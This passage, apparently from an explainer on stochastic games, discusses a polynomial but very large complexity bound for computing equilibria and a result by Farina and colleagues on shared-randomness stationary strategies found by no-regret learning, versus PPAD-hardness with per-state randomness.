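for $|S|$ states, at most $m$ actions per player and an error of $\epsilon$. For the two-state game with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 17 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is polynomial, but it is far beyond what a game of that size should need.

When a single player controls the transitions, Farina and colleagues point to another compromise. The players draw one shared random number at the start and use it to each choose a stationary strategy to follow throughout. No-regret learning finds an equilibrium of this kind efficiently. If the players had to draw a new number at every visit to a state, the problem would be PPAD-hard again.
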